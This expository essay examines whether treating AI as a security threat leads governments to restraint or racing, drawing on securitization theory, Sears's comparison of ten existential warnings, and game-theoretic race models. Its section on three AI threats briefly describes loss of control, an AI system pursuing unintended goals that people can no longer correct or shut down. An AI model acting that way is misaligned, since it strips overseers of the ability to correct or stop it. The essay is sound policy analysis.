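# Treating AI as a Security Threat: Does It Lead to Restraint or to Racing?

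## What securitization means and how it applies to AI

Securitization theory is a body of work in international relations about how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival, and what this newly allows governments to do. Scholars in Copenhagen developed it as the Cold War was ending. Others have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

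Many people who build, study or regulate AI now describe it as a danger to their country or to humanity. Some of them hope the warning will lead governments to slow or limit AI, alone or by treaty. But an official who hears that AI is powerful enough to threaten a country's survival may instead conclude that their own country should get it first.

The history of nuclear weapons supports both expectations. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's arsenals and spent decades enlarging their own, but they also agreed to limits. The Global Governance Forum (2024) lists test bans, prohibitions on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and later treaties between the two rivals that brought substantial reductions. Talk of a threat came before both the arms race and the treaties, so it is not enough to predict which will follow. The outcome may depend more on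 whether people feared the weapon or the rival who had it, and on who had to be convinced.

### How a claim becomes an emergency

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver proposed the idea of securitization in a 1989 working paper. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson call this book the canonical text of the Copenhagen School in *Securitization Theory*.

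Some statements are also actions, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that "security" works in this way. A state representative who calls a development a security matter moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will stop it.

Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 illustrates the parts of securitization. The prime minister, Tony Blair, was the securitizing actor. He named something in need of protection, the referent object (Britain), and something that endangered it (the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held). This alone is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the relevant audience accepts it, which opens the way to extraordinary measures, meaning actions that normal politics would not permit, such as secrecy, emergency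 spending, bans or, in this case, war. Blair had more than one audience, and he went to war with the formal agreement of Parliament but without the moral support of the public, according to *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), which draws on a study by Paul Roe.

The weapons turned out not to exist, but this has no bearing on whether securitization took place, because the theory concerns what people accept, not whether it is true. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that they "do not try to peek behind this" (quoted in Floyd, *Security and the Environment*). Calling a warning about AI a securitizing move therefore does not imply that the warning is false or exaggerated. A warning can be sincere and well founded and still lead to measures that the speaker never wanted.

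In Wæver's 1995 account, only elites who speak with an institutional voice could declare security problems. The 1998 book also included lobbyists and pressure groups. This wider reading suits AI better, since many warnings about AI come from researchers and company leaders. But these people cannot impose an export ban or pay for a national laboratory. They need officials to accept their claim, and those officials can then decide for themselves how to respond.

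The theory's founders disapproved of most securitization because they thought its logic was one of escalation, which bears directly on racing. Wæver modelled the logic of security on Clausewitz's account of war as a contest of wills in which each side's effort drives the other's toward an extreme, and the first rule is to commit everything. In Floyd's summary, the Copenhagen School expects securitization to weaken democracy, close down political debate, and produce conflict and the security dilemma. A security dilemma arises when one state acts to protect itself and other states, unable to tell whether the action is defensive, take precautions in turn, leaving all of them less safe. John Herz gave the classic account in 1950, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a primer on securitization theory, uses the dilemma to show how security measures can have effects that nobody foresaw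 or can control.

On this view, a state that securitizes AI should be expected to race. Floyd thinks this is too general, because securitization does not always lead to conflict or a security dilemma. Floyd also argues that if emergency measures replace ordinary politics, the moral judgment should depend on who benefits. Even the founders accepted that a state facing an aggressor may have no choice, and that the attention a security label brings can be useful. Their pessimistic forecast is best read as a hypothesis about consequences, which cases can support or contradict.

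### Humanity, risk and the way back to ordinary politics

In the Iraq case, the referent object was a nation and the danger came from another state. This is national securitization, the usual kind. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, added the concept of macrosecuritization, which is securitization on a scale above the state. Scholars sometimes apply the term to a bloc of states, such as either side in the Cold War, but the important version for AI has humanity as its referent object. If Blair had argued that weapons of mass destruction endanger everyone, whoever owns them, he would have been making a macrosecuritizing move, and his argument would also have applied to Britain's own nuclear weapons.

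Buzan and Wæver observe that states and similar groups readily cast each other as threats, but that it is harder to find an audience for claims made on behalf of the whole international system. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American texts about AI, adds that no political authority can act for humanity, so macrosecuritization depends on consensus among the major powers. A nation is also easier to unite because it has a definite outsider to unite against. The political scientist Nathan Sears considers national rivalry the main reason past attempts at macrosecuritization failed.

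National securitization and macrosecuritization both treat an issue as an emergency, but a government can take a danger seriously without doing so. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm and which people defend themselves against, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible and which people manage with long-term precaution. Treating Iraq as a risk might have meant open-ended weapons inspections, with a margin for error and no deadline for war.

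Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare the approaches by what each one justifies. Treating an issue as a threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, treating it as a risk justifies precautions such as safety margins, and ordinary politics involves trade-offs against other goods. They call the risk-based approach a type of securitization, whereas Corry insists it is distinct. Corry's usage is more helpful for judging the effects of emergency language, because it leaves a non-emergency case for comparison.

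Some AI policy already fits the risk-based pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and the results of their evaluations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers face similar rules. But they doubt that a government could register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability without securitizing AI first. If they are right, anyone who wants strict limits on AI but dislikes emergency politics must either accept emergency politics or settle for weaker limits.

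Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into normal bargaining. Wæver's slogan for the policy was "less security, more politics". For Iraq, it would have meant dealing with Baghdad through ordinary diplomacy. Wæver had in mind the European détente of the 1970s, when Western governments tried to reassure the communist regimes of Eastern Europe so that they would have less excuse to treat every contact with the West as an attack.

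Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, finds that scholars have used the term "desecuritisation" for four different things. An issue may leave the security agenda while the larger conflict continues. The parties may resolve the danger itself. The issue may drop from view, along with the people it endangers. Or another threat may take its place, which matters for AI because fear of the technology could give way to fear of a foreign country while politics stays in emergency mode. Floyd's study of American environmental policy gives an example of an issue dropping from view. Under George W. Bush, environmental questions lost their security label and then nearly disappeared from the administration's agenda, a precedent that anyone proposing to take AI off the security agenda has to address.

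### What critics dispute

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate, and they gave no way to measure resonance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka collect a series of complaints about this, along with Wæver's own admission that the concept of audience needs a better definition. In the Iraq case, for example, the public withheld its support but Parliament agreed, so whether Blair's move succeeded depends on whose acceptance counts. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent gives somebody the power to act, which for the invasion was Parliament.

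Floyd goes further and drops acceptance as the test. Securitization exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by pointing to the declared threat. The analyst then compares the agent's words with its actions and asks who benefited. Floyd applied this test to the Clinton administrations, which had presented environmental damage as a threat to national security. Their practice did not match their rhetoric, and Floyd concludes that the administration benefited and the American people did not. The test is useful for AI because agencies and companies may gain money or protection from a security label whether or not anyone becomes safer.

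Another criticism, made by McDonald (2008) in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, is that the theory focuses too much on the words of powerful people, on single moments of intervention, and on threats as the only content of security. Bureaucratic practice can turn something into a security matter gradually, without any dramatic speech. Hansen describes securitizations so well established in institutions that nobody needs to argue for them anymore. Adding a computer chip to a list of restricted exports, or making AI a standing item in a defence budget, may do as much to securitize AI as a public warning does, but a researcher who counted only speeches would miss both.

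### Three AI threats and the measures they suggest

A speaker who calls AI a threat may mean that AI systems could escape human control, that a rival state could have them, or that individuals and groups could misuse them. The differences matter because a government chooses its measures according to the source of the danger.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The danger comes from whoever builds such a system, which may well be the government's own contractors or the country's leading companies. An accident in a rival's laboratory would also do harm. The natural referent object is humanity, and the measures that follow are limits on development, preferably shared with rivals, such as caps on the power of new models, required tests before release, and inspections.

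This danger does not fit well with how security institutions work. Wæver made a similar point about the environment, arguing that security traditionally concerns one actor trying to impose its will on another, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional. The damage may be just as serious, but there is no opponent to defend against. An AI system out of control might eventually behave like an opponent. Until such a system exists, the only wills involved are those of its developers, and an audience looking for an enemy has to find one elsewhere.

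A rival state with advanced AI is a familiar kind of enemy. The referent object is the nation, and the obvious responses are to develop the technology faster, build it into the armed forces and keep it from the rival. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider an extreme case in which a state bombs another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

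Misuse covers terrorists, criminals or lone individuals who use AI to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. To prevent this, a government might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Rival states have some shared interest in preventing misuse, since every state wants to keep its monopoly on force. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a state that takes such steps purely to protect itself may also protect other countries.

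All three claims assume that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful, so a speaker who convinces an audience of this while making one claim also lends support to the other two. Suppose a scientist convinces a minister that AI could escape human control. The minister has now also learned that AI is powerful, and may worry most about a foreign government getting it first. The securitizing move has succeeded in the sense that the minister accepts that there is a grave danger, but the minister responds by ordering faster development instead of the limit the scientist asked for.

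Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how people frame the threat and which measures they choose. They reason from examples, many of them hypothetical, so their argument is about what could happen. It still shows that it is too simple to equate talk of humanity with cooperation and talk of the nation with competition. For example, a government that fears loss of control or misuse will harm its own citizens has a national reason to accept limits.

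### Self-restraint, denial and racing

To find out whether security language about AI leads to restraint, one has to decide what counts as restraint. Three outcomes need separate names.

*Self-restraint* means that a state limits its own development or use of a technology, alone or by agreement. *Denial* means that a state limits a rival's access to the technology without limiting itself. *Racing* means that a state speeds up its own development because it fears a rival will get ahead. The table sorts some measures that governments have taken or people have proposed.

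| Measure | Whose AI it limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A government caps the power of models that its own companies may train | Its own | Self-restraint |
| Two rivals agree on the same cap | Both sides' | Self-restraint |
| A government makes its developers restrict what their models can do in biology | Its own, in one field | Self-restraint, of a narrow kind |
| A government forbids the sale of advanced AI chips to a rival | The rival's | Denial |
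| A government makes its companies guard their models against foreign theft | The rival's | Denial |
| A government funds a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence first | Nobody's | Racing |

Export controls are the measure most likely to be misclassified as restraint, because they restrict a dangerous technology and cost the exporting country sales. Yet they leave that country's own laboratories free to work at full speed, and a government may adopt them to keep its lead. Similarly, Britain invaded Iraq to take away its weapons of mass destruction but kept its own nuclear arsenal, so the invasion was not an act of British self-restraint.

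The error would also bias the answer to the main question. Every government that cut off a rival's supplies out of fear would count as evidence that fear produces restraint, when fear of a rival is what drives a race. Denial can itself encourage racing. The targeted country cannot be sure that the controls are defensive, and it has a strong reason to build its own supply of whatever it can no longer buy, which is another case of the security dilemma.

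This does not make denial useless or harmful in itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of rules requiring American companies to protect their model weights, the numerical values that store what a trained AI system has learned. Even if the rules were meant to stop China from copying the models, they would also keep the models from terrorists and might reduce the chance that AI progress accelerates uncontrollably.

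A state can also restrain itself with an aim that resembles denial. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States gave up its biological weapons to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons. This was self-restraint because the United States ended its own programme, and the category depends on the act, not the motive.

A state can also do several of these things at once. It might restrict AI in one military use, race in every other, and block a rival's purchases of chips. A warning may also lead to none of them, if the audience rejects it or if officials adopt the language but change very little, as the Clinton administrations did with the environment.

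## Sears's comparison of ten threats to humanity

Governments sometimes act together when people warn that a technology endangers everyone, but more often they do not. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, compared ten such warnings, including those about AI, in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He concluded that the great powers fail to protect humanity when national securitization (framing a threat as a danger to the nation) prevails over macrosecuritization (framing it as a danger to humanity). Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) record that he defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, and writers date it to either 2022 or 2023. He died in March 2023, before he could turn it into a book.

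Sears's dissertation grew out of an earlier proposal. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind through mutual restraint and resilience, over a time frame of generations. He also warned that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. In the dissertation, he asks why states so seldom follow the kind of policy he had proposed.

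In Sears's theory, the great powers decide how to respond to a threat to humanity because no world authority can act for humanity as a whole. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger, one centred on humanity and the other on the nation. The great powers have a chance to agree on shared limits if the account centred on humanity prevails, but if the national one does, each state puts its own power first because, in Sears's words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

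He names three factors that favour one account or the other: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much influence the advocates of each account have over their own government, and what political leaders already believe about threats. With AI, for example, these factors would favour the national account if China were closing the gap with the United States, if defence officials had better access to the president than scientists did, and if the president already distrusted Beijing.

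Perhaps only a few governments have to agree. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) describes a separate paper in which Sears found that only three states, the United States, Russia and China, have the material capacity to destroy humanity. He argued that these three should count as the great powers.

### The ten cases

| Warning about | Outcome Sears assigns | Reason in his account |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The great powers feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapon |
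| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | The great powers agreed that the danger called for extraordinary action |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | The great powers agreed, as above |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | The great powers agreed, as above |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | The great powers agreed, as above |
| Global warming | Failure | No agreement to put the danger ahead of national interests |
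| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No such agreement |
| AI | Failure | Governments treated AI as a source of national power |
| Climate emergency | Failure | No such agreement |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | No such agreement |

The reasons repeat because Sears explains every case mainly by agreement or rivalry among the great powers. He studied three of the ten threats in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

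Sears concluded that the macrosecuritization of AI had failed. Scientists and others had warned that AI could endanger humanity, but the great powers had come to see it mainly as a means to national supremacy. He thought the growing rivalry between the United States and China made his argument more urgent.

This verdict covers about eight years and stops just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), a critique of Sears's article of the same name, points out that a few months after Sears's death, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was discussing existential risk with the heads of AI companies. Belfield says Sears was planning a further paper, on AI and great-power politics, with a "Superintelligence" scenario and a "Doomsday Machine" scenario. Unlike AI, the other cases on Sears's list had mostly run their course, or at least had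 decades of history behind them, so his entry for AI is best read as a description of where things stood in 2022.

### How much the comparison can show

Part of the result follows from how Sears defines failure. Sears counts a case as a failure when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue calls it an existential threat to humanity, offers a way to survive it, and does not bring about a response from states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This definition combines whether the great powers accept the warning with whether the danger shrinks. They might accept the warning and do too little, or reject it and reduce the danger for other reasons. The claim that national securitization is dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure is therefore partly true by definition.

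The cause is also very close to the effect. The great powers' failure to agree on international control of atomic energy does explain why it never happened, but that explanation is not very informative. It becomes informative if a historian can show that the national account had already prevailed within each government before negotiations broke down. The three detailed studies are long enough to attempt this, but the shorter ones provide much less evidence.

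Belfield questions whether the ban on biological weapons should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The ban counts as a success if the test is reaching an agreement, but it looks more like a failure if the test is reducing the danger. Counting it as a failure would leave three successes and seven failures, and would remove the only success among the cases that Sears studied in detail.

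The choice of cases also limits what the comparison can show. Every case begins with someone's warning on behalf of humanity, so the list leaves out dangers that governments handled through ordinary regulation without such a warning. The comparison can therefore suggest which kind of security language goes with cooperation, but not whether security language works better than a risk-based framing. The second question is at least as important for someone deciding how to talk about AI.

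Belfield would also have included the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defences, as "an excellent example of great power consensus and cooperation". This would be another success, but it would fit poorly with a simple version of the thesis because the two sides were enemies at the time.

The great powers were also rivals during the successes already on the list, all of which date from the Cold War. States opened the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and the debate over nuclear winter also took place in the 1980s. The main climate and biodiversity conventions date from 1992, when great-power rivalry was unusually weak, yet Sears counts both problems as failures. The general level of rivalry therefore does not distinguish the successes from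 the failures. An explanation based on rivalry would have to consider how intense it was over each issue, which is hard to measure without looking at whether the rivals managed to agree.

Sears could answer by pointing to his other conditions. The balance between the superpowers was more settled in 1968 than in 1945, and powerful domestic interests opposed action on the climate. This may well be right, but three conditions can combine in eight ways even if each is simply present or absent, and ten cases are too few to distinguish their effects. The cases also overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the list contains only six distinct dangers.

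The four successes among the ten cases are exactly the four with great-power agreement. If the cases were independent, the probability of this match arising by chance would be 1 in 210. But that calculation also assumes that whoever judged the level of agreement did not know how each case had ended, and anyone studying the history of the ozone layer would know the outcome.

Rivalry may also cause both the national framing and the failure. Two governments that distrust each other will talk about national survival and refuse to give up a weapon. If distrust explains both, persuading officials to speak about humanity would change their speeches but not their policy. The atomic case supports this worry to some extent. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, its author's summary of a 2026 article that builds on Sears, President Truman was only half convinced that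 atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Better advocacy in Washington could hardly have changed Stalin's mind.

Comparing cases that involve the same rivals would best separate the effect of framing from that of rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union banned biological weapons and limited missile defences while they kept building nuclear missiles, so their hostility alone cannot explain the difference. Something about the weapons, or how leaders understood them, must also have mattered. The ten cases show that great powers can agree on a danger to humanity during a rivalry, but not how likely they are to do so with AI.

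### Would macrosecuritization bring restraint?

Hobson and Corry also question Sears's remedy. They doubt that the logic of security can simply be transferred from the nation to humanity. The concept of security that Wæver analysed developed alongside national security institutions, particularly in the United States from around 1940, and it tends to divide the world into "us" and "them". Sears assumed that the logic stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry fear that applying it to humanity would extend the practices of national security to the whole planet.

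In particular, they ask who gets to define humanity and its interests. No one can speak for everyone from a neutral position, and a powerful state could present its own interests as humanity's. For example, a government could justify racing to build the most powerful AI systems by arguing that humanity would be safer in its hands.

Hobson and Corry's other objection is that Sears treats risks to humanity as threats that justify emergency measures. Corry had distinguished threats from risks in his earlier work. Risks are often distant and uncertain, and the emergency has no obvious end. Hobson and Corry give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet to stop people from developing destructive technologies. Even if the great powers did unite around a danger to humanity, the result might be more coercive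 than the restraint Sears wanted.

### Leaders who expect the world to go on

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a different explanation of failure in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded, which contradicts the entries for nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter in Sears's list. They think the obstacle is that calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that human history could end, whereas sovereign states rest on the assumption that it will continue indefinitely.

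In an earlier article, *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) set out the argument more fully for nuclear weapons. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who linked the rise of the modern state to the decline of the belief that history was heading toward a final, universal empire. Medieval emperors had used prophecies of the end of the world to justify their rule, but the rulers of absolutist France and early modern England banned them. If everyone shares a fate, it is hard to justify dividing the world into states that each answer only to themselves, so a leader who truly accepts that humanity could end comes under pressure to give up some sovereignty.

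Most leaders avoid this by "eternalizing" the danger, Uchaev and Kvartalnov's term for reinterpreting it as compatible with humanity's indefinite survival. They may deny that the danger is so severe, as some American strategists did when they argued that a country could survive a nuclear war. Or they may trust in a technical solution, as the Reagan administration did with its planned missile shield. Applied to AI, denial would mean insisting that no system could ever escape human control, and the technical version would mean trusting engineers to solve the problem in time.

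As evidence, Uchaev and Kvartalnov point to people who did take the end of humanity seriously. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for limits on national sovereignty in their 1955 manifesto, as did the writer Jonathan Schell in the 1980s. The recent campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons relies more on law, morality and humanitarian harm, and does not call for such limits. This pattern fits the theory, but the campaign is also a problem for it. The nuclear-armed states refused to join the resulting treaty, even though the campaign asked states to give up much less sovereignty than Russell and Einstein did.

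The theory can explain why climate policy disappointed even as the Cold War was ending, which rivalry cannot. The international climate debate of 1987 to 1992 is one of the two episodes that Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine. However, the theory has trouble explaining successes, because all modern states share the same assumption about time, and a shared assumption cannot explain why they acted on the ozone hole and not on biodiversity.

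The two explanations also predict different archival evidence. If Sears is right, records should show officials admitting in private that a technology endangers humanity but concluding that a rival endangers their country more. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, records should show that officials seldom accepted that humanity could end at all. For AI, Sears's explanation suggests that anyone who wants restraint has to reduce fear of the rival, while the other suggests that they first have to make the danger believable.

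Neither explanation gives much weight to delay. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article behind the summary cited above, uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that a dangerous technology can become entrenched. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, states had built their defence around the bomb and it had become hard to give up. The chance of catastrophe in any one year also seems low, so each government can leave the problem to the next. The article cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, though most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. AI could follow the same course if each new model brings large profits and only a small additional risk.

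Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds a psychological reason why nuclear states do not disarm: their sense of identity has come to depend on their weapons. Neither this dependence nor entrenchment requires intense rivalry, so better relations between the great powers might not be enough to undo either.

### When national fears point the same way

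Sears treats national securitization as competing with macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that national securitization can also serve everyone. They borrow a distinction from Buzan and Wæver, in which the link between national and global security is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what it endangers, and negative when they see each other as the threat.

Their main example is safeguards against AI-aided biological weapons, such as limits on what models can do in biology. Even if the United States adopts these only to prevent attacks on Americans, they also help protect countries such as India, because they deny terrorists help from American models whichever country they target. Other governments have the same reason to act, and the first to do so doesn't have to wait for a treaty.

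Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as a possible route to macrosecuritization. A state already has ministries, laws and a public that expects protection, so national action is easier to start than a global effort. Governments could deal with shared dangers separately, then negotiate over whatever they cannot solve alone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent. In their account, states dismantled their programmes for national reasons and only afterwards negotiated the ban.

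If that account is right, it weakens Sears's reading of his own best-documented success, because calculations of national interest had produced much of the restraint before anyone agreed on a treaty. But the Soviet programme shows that the same calculation can lead another state to cheat. Positive linkage depends on each government reaching the same conclusion about its own interests, and a rival may sign a treaty without having reached it.

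Their other example, protecting American model weights from China, is a harder case because the two states do see each other as the threat. Keeping the models from terrorists too is a side effect. Denying access this way could even make racing more attractive, since a company or government has more reason to pay for a lead that nobody can steal.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that the linkage can turn negative. They expect national securitization to bring militarization, larger investment and less caution if governments care most about beating a rival to transformative AI. The outcome depends on whether officials fear the technology or the other state more, and on how much advantage they expect AI to bring. The biology safeguards are a comparatively easy test, because a state gives up little of its lead by making it harder for a chatbot to help with a pathogen. It would give up far more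 by capping the general power of its models, and a government that feared losing control of AI might still refuse such a cap if it feared China more.

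## What game models say about fear and racing

Game theory can help work out what two governments have reason to do if they fear a technology, each other, or both. A model assigns each side a number, called a payoff, for every possible outcome. Analysts use these payoffs to work out which choice serves each side best, given what the other may do. A securitizing move about AI is an attempt to change the payoffs in an official's mind. Because models take the payoffs as given, they can show what would follow if a warning persuaded someone, but not whether it will.

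### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −L − c1 |
| **Race** | V − c1 | −c2 |

A state gains V from leading and loses L if the other state leads. Its expected loss from an AI catastrophe, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, is c1 if one state races and c2 if both do. A catastrophe harms both states wherever it starts, so a state that shows restraint while the other races still bears c1.

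The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates of anything.

| Case | V | L | c1 | c2 | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Little fear of the technology | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| (b) Greater fear of the technology | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −9 | −6 |
| (c) Greater fear of the rival as well | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −13 | −6 |
| (d) A second racer adds great danger | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 | −1 | −9 | −12 |

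In case (a), if the rival restrains, a state gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraining. If the rival races, the state gets −2 by racing and −5 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to restrain don't help, because each state gains by breaking its own.

In case (b), both governments have come to fear the technology more. Racing alone now brings a loss of 1, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to race. But if the rival races, restraint brings a loss of 9 and racing a loss of 6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither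 side can gain by changing its choice alone.

The choice then depends on p, the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint has an expected payoff of −9(1 − p), and racing has one of −p − 6(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when p ≥ 3(1 − p), which means p must be at least 75%, so a government that thought the odds were even would race. Wagman (2026) also says, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give the governments this confidence even if they don't trust each other.

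In case (c), the two governments fear each other more. The game is still a stag hunt, but a government that restrains itself alone now loses 13, and the required probability rises to 87.5%. The governments fear the technology as much as before, yet they are less likely to restrain themselves.

In case (d), a second racer makes a catastrophe much more likely, perhaps because two rushed projects offer more chances for an accident. Restraint is best whatever the other state does. Even against a racing rival, it leads to a loss of 9, compared with 12 for racing. This holds only when the added danger, c2 − c1, exceeds L, and here the added danger is 7 and L is 4. If fear of the rival raised L to 8, each state would again race if the other did.

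A state that expects its rival to restrain compares V with c1, and a state that expects its rival to race compares L with c2 − c1. A warning that makes AI seem more important in every respect, raising all four numbers in the same proportion, therefore doesn't change the state's choice. If all four double in case (a), the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. An official who learns from a scientist that AI is powerful has a reason to consider restraint only if the danger has grown more than the prize. Greater fear of the technology alone does favor restraint. With c1 = 10 and c2 = 11 in case (b), a one-in-three chance that the rival restrains is enough to justify restraint. But fear of the rival may raise V along with L, because leading is also a way to avoid being dominated. If V rises from 4 to 6 in case (b), with c1 and c2 at their original values, the prisoner's dilemma returns.

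### Hostility and cutting corners

Published models differ in what the players can choose. In the earliest well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams all build AI and choose only how carefully to do it. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

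If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. The number of teams is n, the enmity between them is e, and µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the probability of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 80%. If each team in the two-team example learns its own skill level, or both teams' levels, the probability rises from 50% to about 67%, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched take more risks.

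In this model, enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Convincing the teams that a disaster would be worse than they thought therefore has the same effect as making them less hostile, provided they do not also come to value winning more.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, either state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Greater enmity between the states never reduces the risk of disaster in the model, but the effect of a close race depends on how hostile they are. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners in the hope of overtaking the leader, and the danger falls if it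 catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, summarizes the result as a warning about closely matched competitors and omits the case in which catching up reduces the danger.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, states that would have held back may decide to use it, and the total risk can rise. A government that treats AI purely as an engineering problem could therefore make a race more dangerous if it only partly solves the safety problem.

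Both models assume that each side would rather lose than suffer a disaster. They don't cover a leader who would prefer extinction to defeat, and a leader who tells the public that the two would be equally bad is a borderline case.

### How much fear of the technology is enough?

Several models from 2025 and 2026 include restraint as an explicit choice, and these come closest to the worked example. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still builds it first with probability x, which is less than one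 half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

Before subtracting the shared cost of the danger, c, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from accelerating alone. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so both countries race if c is 1. If c is 4, restraint is worthwhile for a country that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to restrain.

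The loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so this model has no counterpart to case (d). Abraham and colleagues call this a limitation and note that a second accelerating country might add to the danger.

An extended version of the model runs over many rounds, and artificial general intelligence may arrive in any of them. Even countries in a prisoner's dilemma can then sustain restraint, if slower development benefits them enough in the meantime and each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat is weak if the race may end in the next round. Security language usually stresses urgency, and telling governments that the decisive moment is very near removes one reason for rivals to cooperate, unless the warning also makes them fear the technology more than they want to win.

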